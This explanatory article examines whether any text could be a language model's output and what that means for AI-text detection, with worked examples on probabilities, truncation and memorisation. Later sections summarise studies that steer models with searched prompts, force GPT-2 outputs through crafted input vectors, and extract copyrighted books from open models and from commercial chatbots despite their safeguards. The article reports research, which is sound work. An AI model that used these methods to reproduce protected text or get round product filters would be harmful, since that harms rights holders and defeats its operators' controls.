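# Can any text be the output of a language model? What this means for telling who wrote it

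## How a language model gives a probability to a text, and what a detector has to decide

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by running such a program repeatedly, adding one piece at a time. Since late 2022, when these programs began to write clean prose, teachers, editors and prize juries have wanted to know whether a person or a program wrote a given text. AI-text detection is the attempt to answer that question from the text itself. One difficulty is that a language model gives some probability, however small, to almost any sequence of words, so almost any sentence could in principle have come from one, including sentences people wrote long before such models existed.

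In May 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation named "The Serpent in the Grove", by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, one of the regional winners of its annual short story prize. The story contains the sentence "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink." The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* quoted it as a typical chatbot simile, vaguely pleasing and logically incoherent, and concluded that a machine had written the story. Pangram, an online detector, also classified the story as machine-written. After a month of interviews with the winners and a review of their drafts, notes and time-stamped files, the Foundation's director-general, Razmi Farook, wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) that she was satisfied no winner had used AI to write a story. Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June (Scroll.in, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short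 Story Prize*, 2026).

From style alone, at least one reader found evidence both for and against a chatbot having written the story. The critic in the New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) counted its endless humming and hushing as signs of a chatbot, but thought "Sun on galvanise is a cruel instrument" too opaque for a program that tends towards scrupulous correctness. Either a model or a person could have written any of these sentences, so the argument from style depends on how often each would write them. Stating that argument exactly takes some knowledge of where a model's probabilities come from.

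### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads and writes only tokens from a finite vocabulary that its designers fix in advance. Each token is a word, a piece of a word or a single byte. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024), a set of university course notes, describes how the model scores these tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and it holds another vector of the same length for every token in the vocabulary. For each token, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the token's score, or "logit", which measures how well the token fits the context. Scores can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities.

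The softmax function converts them. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the score of token *i*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The girl smiled like sunrise over a", and suppose (quite unrealistically, since real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens or more) that only four tokens exist. With invented scores of 2, 1, 0 and −3, the arithmetic goes like this:

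| Next token | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hill | 2 | 7.389 | 0.66 |
| bay | 1 | 2.718 | 0.24 |
| roof | 0 | 1.000 | 0.09 |
| sink | −3 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

The third column adds up to 11.157, and dividing each entry by that total gives the fourth column. A higher score gives a higher probability, and even a negative score gives a positive probability. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to all four scores would not change them. The gap of five between "hill" and "sink" makes "hill" $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as "sink".

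### The probability of a whole text

To get from one token to a text, the program adds the chosen token to the text so far and computes a fresh set of scores. The probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities along the way. A special stop symbol marks the end, and it needs a probability too:

$$p(y_1 \dots y_T) = p(\text{stop} \mid y_1 \dots y_T) \times \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

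The vertical bar means "given". In an example from Cotterell and colleagues, "The" has a probability of 0.04 as the first token, "best" has 0.13 after "The", and stopping has 0.22 after "The best". The two-word text "The best" therefore has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144. Without the last factor, the product is 0.0052, which is the probability that a text *begins* with "The best". For a sentence taken from the middle of a story, every factor also depends on the pages before it.

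A rule can give valid probabilities at each step without the probabilities of all finite texts adding up to one. Cotterell and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. If the first toss is heads, the coin shows heads for ever; if it is tails, each later step is equally likely to be another tails or the end of the sequence. The finite sequences have a total probability of only one half, because the other half belongs to the endless sequence of heads. Strictly speaking, a language model is a rule under which the probabilities of all finite texts add up to one.

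In ordinary use, a language model starts from a prompt, the text that a user or a company gives it before it begins to write. Each factor in the product is then conditional on the prompt as well as on the earlier words. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, give an invented example with the prompt "Complete the sentence: The sun". The next word is "is" with probability 0.40 and "also" with probability 0.20. The word "rises" then has probability 0.88 after "also", because of Hemingway's title *The Sun Also Rises*, but only 0.001 after "is". Multiplying these gives "also rises" a probability of 0.176 and "is rises" a probability of 0.0004, even though "is" was the more likely first word.

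Changing the prompt can affect the probabilities as much as changing a word. In the example of the four endings, a prompt that asks for similes from the kitchen might raise the score of "sink" from −3 to 3 and leave the other scores unchanged. The probability of "sink" would then rise from 0.004 to 0.64. The probability of "hill" would fall from 0.66 to 0.24, even though its score would stay the same, because all the tokens share one total.

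The probability that a model writes a particular text is therefore undefined until the prompt is specified, and someone examining a finished text usually does not have the prompt. They can instead reason about an average over the prompts that people actually give. If one user in a hundred asks for kitchen similes and the rest get the ordinary scores, the probability of "sink" is 0.99 × 0.0045 + 0.01 × 0.644, or about 0.011. This is more than double its ordinary probability, and most of it comes from the users who ask for kitchen similes. The same kind of average, taken over whole texts, gives the machine distribution, which is the set of probabilities that a given model, in a given use, will produce each possible text.

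### Picking the tokens

The model produces a list of probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, chooses one token from the list. The simplest rule is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the toy example, with its ordinary scores, this rule would end the sentence with "sink" about once in 224 tries. Another rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token, so the sentence ends with "hill" every time. Truncation rules remove unlikely tokens from the list before drawing.

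A setting called temperature divides every score by a number $\tau$ before the softmax. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. At $\tau = 0.5$ the gaps between scores double, so the probability of "hill" rises to 0.87 and that of "sink" drops to about 0.00004. At $\tau = 2$ the gaps halve, and the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.04. As the temperature approaches zero, the result approaches greedy decoding, and as it grows without limit, the tokens approach equal probability. The same model under two different decoding rules counts as two different sources when the task is to tell who wrote a text.

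Outsiders can sometimes get a model's exact probabilities. Anyone can download models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma and compute them, and Radvand and colleagues note that some commercial services, including one of OpenAI's, report them for each token. Anthropic's service for Claude does not, so an outsider has to estimate them by requesting the next token many times from the same starting text and counting how often each one appears. In Radvand and colleagues' experiments, their test performed nearly as well in most settings with estimates from a thousand samples as with the exact probabilities.

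### One text, two proposed sources

A detector has to decide which of two proposed sources, a human or a machine, produced a finished text. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, compares the sources to two lotteries with the same enormous set of tickets, one for each possible text. The human lottery draws text *x* with probability $P_H(x)$, and the machine lottery draws it with probability $P_M(x)$. The detector sees the winning ticket and has to say which lottery it came from.

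This picture leaves out texts that people and machines wrote together. It also treats the two distributions as known, but nobody could write down the human one, and Schnell offers both as a thought experiment. Someone also has to name the two sources first. In the quarrel over Nazir's story, the sources were "a chatbot" and "a person". A university that has banned one model may want to distinguish it from every other source, including other models, while a company may want to distinguish the models it has approved from a list of those it has not. Radvand and colleagues build separate tests for these two uses.

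The four endings are enough to define the quantities involved in such a choice. In this example, the machine uses the ordinary scores and plain random drawing, and people finishing the same sentence would write the four endings with the probabilities in the third column, which are also invented.

| Ending | Machine | Human | Machine ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|
| hill | 0.662 | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| bay | 0.244 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
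| roof | 0.090 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| sink | 0.0045 | 0.10 | 0.045 |

The *support* of a source is the set of texts that it gives a probability above zero. Here both sources have all four endings in their support. Under greedy decoding, the machine's support would contain only "hill".

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the text under one source divided by its probability under the other, as in the last column. A person is about 22 times as likely as the machine to end the sentence with "sink". Statisticians often take the logarithm, which is positive when the text is more probable under the machine and negative when it is more probable under the human. It is about 0.5 for "hill" and about −3.1 for "sink". The probability that a machine wrote the text depends on both this ratio and the base rate, which is the share of machine-written texts in the pile the text came from.

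A detector needs a rule for turning the ratio into an answer. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the standard rule, in which the detector answers "machine" if the text is at least as probable under the machine as under the human, and "human" otherwise. In the table, this rule gives the answer "machine" only for "hill".

Two numbers describe how any such rule behaves. The *detection rate* is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. For the rule that flags only "hill", these are 0.66 and 0.40. Lowering the bar, so that a ratio of 0.5 is enough, adds "bay" to the flagged endings and raises the two rates to 0.91 and 0.70. (The literature has several names for the same things. Schnell, like most medical writers, calls the detection rate "sensitivity". For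 statisticians who start from the assumption that a person wrote the text, a false positive is a "Type I error" and a missed machine text a "Type II error".)

The error rates belong to a particular rule. *Total variation distance* belongs to the pair of sources, whatever rule anyone applies to them. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event, where an event is any collection of texts:

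$$\mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_M) = \max_E \, \lvert P_H(E) - P_M(E) \rvert$$

In the table the event with the largest gap is "the sentence ends with *hill*", and the distance is 0.662 − 0.40, or about 0.26. Schnell computes it another way, by adding up the differences text by text and halving the sum:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_H, P_M) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x \lvert P_H(x) - P_M(x) \rvert$$

The four differences are 0.262, 0.056, 0.110 and 0.096, and half their sum is again 0.26. Each column adds up to one, so the machine's surplus on "hill" equals its combined shortfall on the other three endings, and the full sum counts the same gap twice. The figure is also the detection rate minus the false-positive rate of the rule that flags only "hill". *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses this distance, taken over all possible texts, to derive a limit on every detector. The distance is 0 when the two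 sources give every text the same probability, and 1 when they have no text in common, for example if the machine only ever wrote "hill" and people only ever wrote "sink".

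## Is every text a possible output?

If a model could not have produced a text, it gives that text a probability of zero, so the likelihood ratio is also zero. In a disputed case, this would prove that the model did not write the text. The claim that any text might have come from a language model implies that no such text exists. For the bare model, which uses the softmax probabilities unchanged, the claim follows in four steps.

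1. The tokens can spell any string. Computers store text as bytes, of which there are only 256 different ones, and many current vocabularies include every byte as a token alongside the longer pieces. A Trinidadian place name, a Chinese character and a typing error therefore all have some spelling in tokens. (A vocabulary of whole words would fail here, because a word missing from it has no spelling at all.)
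2. The softmax never returns zero, however low a token's score. If "sink" had scored −30 instead of −3 in the example of the four endings, its probability would have been about $8 \times 10^{-15}$, which is still above zero.
3. The probability of a text is a product of such numbers, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive.
4. The stop symbol gets its probability from the same softmax, so the model can end the text after any token.

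These steps don't depend on whether a text is grammatical or makes sense, and they hold after every prompt and at every temperature above zero.

### Why designers removed the zeros

Early statistical models of language gave some sentences a probability of zero. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the preceding word or few words in a large collection of text. If "ideas" never followed "green" in the collection, its probability after "green" is zero. Every sentence that contains "green ideas" then has probability zero too, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words.

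Noam Chomsky used a sentence of this kind to argue against statistical models in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). He compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Presumably nobody had ever said either one, so a statistical model would rule out both as equally remote from English. But any English speaker accepts the first as grammatical and rejects the second. Chomsky concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "statistically probable".

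Engineers later removed the zeros by smoothing, which moves a little probability from word sequences in the collection to those that aren't in it. The simplest method adds one to every count. If "green" occurs 500 times in the collection and the vocabulary has 10,000 words, a word that never followed "green" gets a probability of 1/10,500 instead of zero. This makes both Chomsky's sentence and the reversed one possible, with about the same probability.

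Fernando Pereira answered the rest of the objection in "Formal grammar and information theory: together again?" (2000). His model, trained on newspaper text, sorted words into 16 hidden classes. It could then predict "ideas" after "green" from the kinds of word that follow words like "green", even though the pair never appeared in its training text. The model made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as its reversal. So a statistical model can treat two unseen sentences as possible and still make one far more probable than the other.

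Neural language models need no separate smoothing step because their training already penalizes zero probabilities. As Hewitt, Manning and Liang explain in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022), the penalty for each word in the training text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. The penalty is 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and 13.8 for one in a million, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Language is too complex for a model to learn exactly which words can never come next, so the model leaves a little probability on all of them.

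### Endless strings and alternative spellings

A model can have a positive chance of stopping at every step and still give all finite texts a total probability below one. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give the example of a model that can only write the letter "a" or stop. Its chance of stopping is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 after one letter, 0.12 after two, and $1/(e^t+1)$ after *t* letters. This chance is always positive, but it shrinks so fast that the model has a probability of about 0.702 of ever stopping. With the remaining probability of about 0.298, it writes a's forever. If the chance of stopping shrinks more slowly, from one half to a third to a quarter and so on, the model eventually stops with probability one.

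One can tell the two cases apart by adding up the chances of stopping at each step, given that the text has got that far. In the first example the sum never passes 0.97. In the second it grows without limit, so the probability of an endless text is zero. Du and colleagues call a model of the second kind "tight".

Every Transformer with a fixed number of layers is provably tight, meaning that its text ends with probability 1. (The Transformer is the design behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots.) The vectors that represent the tokens lie within a bounded region, and a fixed stack of layers maps that region into another bounded region, however long the text grows. The scores therefore stay within fixed limits, so the chance of stopping at each step never falls below some fixed positive number. The sum of these chances over all steps then grows without limit, which makes the model tight.

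The same limits on the scores also set a lower bound on the probability of every other token. If the smallest of these bounds is $\varepsilon$, then a text of *T* tokens has a probability of at least $\varepsilon^{T+1}$ after any prompt. This result is slightly stronger than the one the four steps give, though $\varepsilon$ may be extremely small.

A string can also be split into tokens in several ways. The word "sunrise" may be a single token, "sun" followed by "rise", or seven separate letters. The string's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its splits. Programs that score a text usually compute only the default split, so they slightly underestimate this probability. This hardly matters for the bare model, because every split has a positive probability. It matters more once a decoding rule removes tokens, because a string becomes impossible only when the rule blocks all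 of its splits.

### Decoding rules that put the zeros back

Sampling from the full list of tokens tends to make long texts worse, so designers often cut the list first. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens at each step, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. With *k* = 2 in the example of the four endings, only "hill" and "bay" remain, with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With *p* = 0.95, "hill" and "bay" together reach only 0.906, so "roof" stays too, but "sink" is impossible under both methods.

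The number of tokens that top-p keeps varies widely with the context. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, allows more than ten thousand continuations after "The". For a document that starts with "Donald", the model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96. With *p* = 0.95, top-p removes every word except "Trump", so the document cannot begin with "Donald Duck".

Hewitt and colleagues explain truncation as the reversal of smoothing. They picture the model's probabilities as a mixture:

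$$P_\theta = \lambda P^* + (1-\lambda)\,Q$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the distribution the model computes for the next word, $P^*$ is the true distribution, and $Q$ is a smoothing distribution that is almost uniform over the vocabulary. The weight $\lambda$ is close to one. If it is 0.99 and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, smoothing adds only about 0.0000002 to each word's probability, but on average one word in a hundred is drawn from $Q$. A 500-word text would then contain about five words chosen almost uniformly at random.

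One such word can ruin everything after it. Hewitt and colleagues show this with an n-gram model that looks back four words and is smoothed with a uniform distribution. Once the model draws a word that never followed the previous four in its training data, it has no counts for the new sequence either, so it can draw the next word only from the uniform distribution. The output becomes gibberish such as "uncle cowork Carssoild Gareth".

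Truncation is meant to keep the words that $P^*$ allows and discard those included only because of *Q*. It cannot do this perfectly, because a word that people do use may have as low a probability as one included only by smoothing. Top-p also removes words that are quite likely. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so *p* = 0.95 rules out "My name was". Hewitt and colleagues propose a rule that removes a word only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and given how spread out the probabilities are. In their tests, readers found the long documents it produced more plausible than those from top-p.

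Hewitt and colleagues say that the mixture is an idealisation, and nobody can observe its two parts separately. If it is roughly right, though, it weakens the claim that a model "could have written" an odd sentence. The sentence may get its positive probability from hedging, and designers cut the tail of the list to keep that hedging out of the output.

Greedy decoding is the most restrictive method, because it leaves only one possible text for each prompt. It can exclude even a fairly likely text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Under top-k sampling, Llama 1 13B has a 0.143 probability of continuing a passage with Fitzgerald's exact words. Greedy decoding never produces them, because it chooses a different token at some point.

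### How much real prose truncation rules out

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) shows how often these rules exclude real prose. The experimenters took 10,000 passages from the e-mails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave the beginning of each passage to Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and calculated the probability that it would continue with the employee's actual words. That probability was exactly zero for roughly 9,000 passages under top-k with *k* = 40, and for slightly fewer under top-p with *p* = 0.9. Under plain random drawing, every continuation had a probability above zero.

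Cooper, Lemley and colleagues repeated the test on the same model and on the smaller Pythia 1B in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Each passage had 100 tokens, and the first 50 served as the prompt. With Pythia 1B and *k* = 40, only about 5.5% of the continuations had a probability above zero. The passages came from the model's training data, on which one might expect it to do better than on fresh prose.

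Their main study uses the same setting to score passages from 200 books and see which ones a model has memorised. Each continuation is 50 tokens long, or about forty words. If any of those tokens is not among the 40 most likely at its position, the continuation has a probability of exactly zero after that prompt.

Suppose each token in a human text has a 95% chance of being among the model's top 40, independently of the others. The probability that 50 tokens in a row all stay inside the limit is then $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, which is close to what the Enron tests found. Pythia is a small model from 2023, and a better one would rank people's actual words higher. But even at 99.5% per token, only about 8% of 500-token texts would stay inside the limit. Tokens are not actually independent, so these figures are only rough estimates. They suggest that, for a fixed prompt and a setting like *k*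 = 40, most human texts of a page or more are impossible outputs.

The counts somewhat overstate how much text truncation rules out, because they cover only the default spelling of each text in tokens. If the token "carelessness" falls outside the top 40, the model may still be able to write "care" and then "lessness". The settings also vary between systems. With *p* = 1, or with *k* as large as the vocabulary, truncation removes nothing.

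### Rounding, limits and filters

The four steps assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and whether a small probability becomes zero depends on how the program stores its numbers. In the common 16-bit format, float16, the smallest positive number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so a token's probability becomes zero if its score is more than about 17 below the top score. In the usual 32-bit format, the gap has to exceed about 100.

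Rounding can also produce a probability of zero for a text that the model can write. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.1 each give a text a probability of $10^{-1000}$, which is too small for standard number formats, so a program that multiplied the token probabilities would report zero. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by adding logarithms instead. Generating text doesn't involve this multiplication, because each step uses only the probabilities for the next token.

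The source of randomness also limits which texts a model can produce. Programs usually choose tokens using random-looking numbers computed from a starting value, called the seed. A 64-bit seed has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, so a given program can produce at most that many different texts from one prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more sequences than that at a length of only five tokens. Strictly speaking, then, nearly all texts are impossible outputs of such a program for any given prompt. This fact has little practical use, because finding out which texts are possible would mean trying every seed.

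Companies add limits when they build a product. A service that caps its replies at 8,000 tokens gives zero probability to any longer reply, though a user can ask for a long story one chapter at a time. Some services use a second program to withhold replies that break their rules or reproduce a protected text, so a blocked reply has zero probability in that product. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter.

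Another kind of zero comes from the geometry of the scores. A token's score is the product of its own vector and the vector for the context. In the simplest case, the vectors are single numbers. If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the token at 3 gets the highest score when the context's value is positive, and the token at 1 gets it when the value is negative. The token at 2 can never have the highest score alone, because its value lies between the other two. The same thing can happen with longer vectors when one token's vector lies inside the shape that the others span.

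Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for tokens that can never be the most probable choice and found them in 13. All 13 were among the 143 translation models; the seven language models, which included GPT-2, had none. Nearly all the affected tokens were rare fragments, such as stray character combinations. Only two were recognisable word stems, one of which was "erecti", from "erection" and similar words. The affected tokens still have a positive probability, so they are impossible to output only when a program always takes the most probable token. Even then, the model can often write the same word with other tokens.

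### What a prompt can restore

The zeros from truncation depend on the prompt, so a different prompt can remove them. The most direct way is to ask the model to repeat a sentence. If a user types "Repeat this sentence exactly: The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink", each word moves to the top of the list in its turn, including "sink", which was at the bottom. Top-k and top-p both keep the top token, and greedy decoding picks it, so none of these rules prevents the model from producing the sentence.

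For a capable model and an ordinary sentence, the probability of a correct repetition is close to one. If each token had a probability of 0.999, a sentence of 12 tokens would come out right 99% of the time and a text of 1,000 tokens 37% of the time. Long or very strange texts leave more room for slips, and a filter may block some requests. (Whether a model that copies a sentence has *written* it is another matter.)

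How far a short prompt can steer a model is less obvious. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What's the Magic Word?* on three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token. Then they searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the excerpt, would make the target the model's most likely next token. They built prompts of up to three tokens one token at a time. For longer prompts, they swapped tokens in and out, guided by each swap's estimated effect on the target's probability. They excluded the trivial solution in which the user overrides the model and writes the target into the output.

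| Target token | How often a prompt of up to ten tokens made it the top choice |
|---|---|
| The word that really came next in Wikipedia | Over 97% (all three models) |
| One of the model's own 75 most likely tokens | At least 85% (all three models) |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46% (Falcon-7b) |

The third row is the most surprising, because some tokens near the very bottom of the ranking rose to the top with a prompt of four tokens or fewer. Among the tokens that Bhargava and colleagues could reach, those that started lower did not need noticeably longer prompts. The figures are minimums, because a failed search does not prove that no prompt exists. However, each target was a single token, and steering a model through a whole sentence is much harder.

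Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one text, so a model can't have more outputs than prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts and about $10^{235}$ fifty-token texts. Nearly all of these texts therefore have no ten-token prompt that produces them. Most of them are gibberish, but the limit holds for any model. For a greedy model to produce an arbitrary text, the prompt has to contain about as much information as the text, as a request to repeat the text does.

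Someone with access to a model's files can control its output more than someone who can only type a prompt. The model turns each token of a prompt into a vector, and with the files one can feed in vectors that match no token. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that for every output a Transformer of the usual design could give, some input of this kind produces it. The proof uses the structure of each layer, which rescales its input *x* to a standard size, computes some function *f* of the result, and adds *x* back in. The rescaling keeps the contribution of *f* within a fixed limit, while *x* can be arbitrarily large. To produce a target *y*, *x* must equal *y* minus the contribution of *f*, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a classical result in topology, guarantees that such an *x* exists.

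As a demonstration, researchers got GPT-2 to output a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, published years after the model was trained. The result does not directly cover ordinary use, in which people type tokens and the model generates one token after another. But it does mean that a sentence's presence in a model's output does not by itself prove that the sentence was in the training data, at least when the inputs are as artificial as these.

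Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, distinguish a weak and a strong sense in which a chatbot can produce a result. In the weak sense, some prompt leads to the desired result with a probability above zero, however small. In the strong sense, which they call almost certain reachability, a user can steer the chatbot there with probability one. They argue that a well-trained chatbot is steerable in both senses, but their argument concerns meanings, which they define as groups of equivalent sentences, so a paraphrase would count as a success. Their result therefore does not settle disputes about authorship, where the exact words matter.

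The distinction applies here too. With the ordinary prompt and plain random drawing, "sink" appears about once in 224 tries, so it is reachable in the weak sense. A user who tries 1,000 times has about a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. Under top-k with *k* = 2, it never appears, however many times the user tries. Asking for the exact sentence makes "sink" nearly certain on the first try.

### What a zero can rule out

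A probability of zero can refute an accusation that is specific enough. Suppose a teacher alleges that a student typed a certain question into a certain open model, set to choose only from the 40 most likely tokens (*k* = 40), and handed in the answer unchanged. Anyone can download the model, give it the question followed by the essay, and look up the rank of each token. If one token ranks 5,000th at its position, the model could not have chosen it, and the allegation is false as stated. Temperature doesn't affect this test because it changes the probabilities but not the ranks. The test is stricter for greedy decoding, because every token has to rank first. If the model draws from its full vocabulary, the test can't rule out any text.

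The test needs some care in borderline cases. A token that ranks 41st on one computer might rank 40th on another that rounds differently. Cooper and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 changed slightly when they switched from one 16-bit number format to another. The examiner also has to consider other spellings of the same words and any hidden instructions that the program places before the user's question. The test can only rule out that the essay is the model's unchanged output. If the student replaced one word by hand, the whole essay may have a probability of zero even though the model wrote everything else.

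The test may be impossible to run on a commercial model whose probabilities outsiders can only estimate by sampling. A token that doesn't appear in 1,000 samples may have a probability of zero or of one in 10,000.

Most accusations are much vaguer than the teacher's. The critics of Nazir's story said that a chatbot had written it, but did not name the model, the prompt or the settings. To refute them with zero probabilities, someone would have to show that no available model could produce the story after any prompt. The prompts would include drafts of the story, detailed outlines of it, and the story itself with a request to repeat it. No search could cover them all, and the attempt would fail anyway because a model can repeat a story it is given.

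Whether every text is a possible output depends on the system and on whether the prompt is fixed. If a Transformer's tokens can spell every string, and it computes exactly and draws at random from its full list of tokens, then every finite text has a probability above zero after every prompt. A real system that cuts the list gives a probability of exactly zero to many texts after any given prompt, including most long human texts if the cut is severe. But given the right prompt, a capable model will probably produce nearly any text that fits within the system's length limit and passes its filters.

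## How likely a model is to produce a given text

A model that draws from its full list of tokens can produce any sentence, but nearly every sentence is too improbable for anyone ever to see the model produce it. Suppose a person wrote a sentence of 20 tokens, and the model gives those tokens a geometric mean probability of one in 20. The sentence then has a probability of $1/20^{20}$, or about 1 in $10^{26}$. At a thousand tries per second, the model would need about $10^{16}$ years to have a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

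A probability this low is not by itself strong evidence that the model did not write the sentence, because the sentences a model does write are improbable too. The tokens in its own prose tend to have higher probabilities, so suppose they average one in five. A typical 20-token sentence then has a probability of about 1 in $10^{14}$. The model can still easily produce such a sentence, because there are around $10^{14}$ of them and it has to end up with one. Getting the same sentence again would take about 3,000 years on average at a thousand tries per second. For a 500-token essay with the same average, the probability is about 1 in $10^{349}$.

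Similarly, any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in $10^{68}$, yet every shuffle produces an order that improbable. A text's tiny probability is therefore no evidence against the claim that a machine wrote it, because almost every particular text is improbable whoever or whatever wrote it.

The evidence for who wrote a text is the likelihood ratio, which is how likely one source is to write it relative to the other. Suppose people would choose the tokens of the first sentence with an average probability of one in 15, compared with one in 20 for the model. This small difference multiplies over 20 tokens, so a person is about 315 times as likely as the model to write the sentence. If the human average is also one in 20, the two are equally likely to write it. If it is one in 25, the model is about 87 times as likely as a person to write it, even though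 the model's probability of doing so is still only 1 in $10^{26}$.

### The typing monkey

People often compare a language model to a monkey that hits typewriter keys at random and, given enough time, types the works of Shakespeare. In their study of memorised books, Cooper and colleagues consider a monkey that picks from the 32,000 tokens of the first Llama models, all with the same probability. Any particular run of 71 tokens has a probability of $(1/32{,}000)^{71}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-320}$. With a 72nd token, a computer rounds the product to zero. The rounding does not change what the monkey can type, but Cooper and colleagues conclude from it that even the monkey cannot produce every sequence.

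If a language model gives the tokens of a 71-token passage an average probability of one in five, the whole passage has a probability of about $10^{-50}$, which is $10^{270}$ times the monkey's. Even if the average is one in 20, the model is about $10^{227}$ times as likely as the monkey to produce the passage. Both probabilities are still far too small for anyone to get the passage by repeated tries.

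### Memorised text

Some long human texts are an exception. Researchers call a text "memorised" when a model gives that exact sequence an unusually high probability because it was in the training data. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues compute the probability that a model, given 50 tokens of a book, continues with exactly the next 50. They can do this in one pass through the model, without generating any text. They count the passage as memorised if the probability is at least 0.1%.

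A 50-token text reaches this threshold only if its tokens have an average probability of about 87%. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* points out that at most three of the tokens can have a probability as low as 10%. At most nine can be anything other than the model's first choice. For comparison, 50 tokens with a probability of 20% each have a combined probability of about $10^{-35}$.

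Cooper and colleagues applied the measure to 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The researchers drew half the books at random and chose the other half, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. In each book they started a new passage every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They worked out how much of the book's text lay inside at least one continuation whose probability exceeded a given threshold.

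Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but the exceptions were large. The table illustrates this with two novels, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models in the table were trained on both.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, at 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 1% or more | *Sandman Slim*, at 50% or more |
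|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% of the text | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

An average over the whole collection hides these differences. Llama 3.1 70B reaches the 0.1% threshold for only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3.

The researchers then tried to extract all of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, using a decoding rule with no randomness. They supplied only the opening characters, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and the chapter headings. Otherwise, the model continued from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 in a word-by-word comparison, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling, such as "Mom" for "Mum".

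Exact matching also misses copies with trivial differences. Allowing up to five token edits raises Llama 1 13B's probability of continuing the passage from *The Great Gatsby* from 0.143 to at least 0.716. For Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of the novel reach the 0.1% threshold only when such edits are allowed. Of these, 1,289 have zero probability in their exact wording because top-k removes one of their tokens. Sometimes the only difference is a space after a dash. On Wikipedia, allowing small edits raises the share of passages counted as memorised by OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%, while the share for articles newer than the model stays near zero.

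Commercial chatbots can reproduce books too, despite their safeguards. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1 (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). These figures come from single runs with different settings, so we can't use them to rank the models. Most of the experiments on other books in copyright recovered 10% or less.

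### Telling memory from chance

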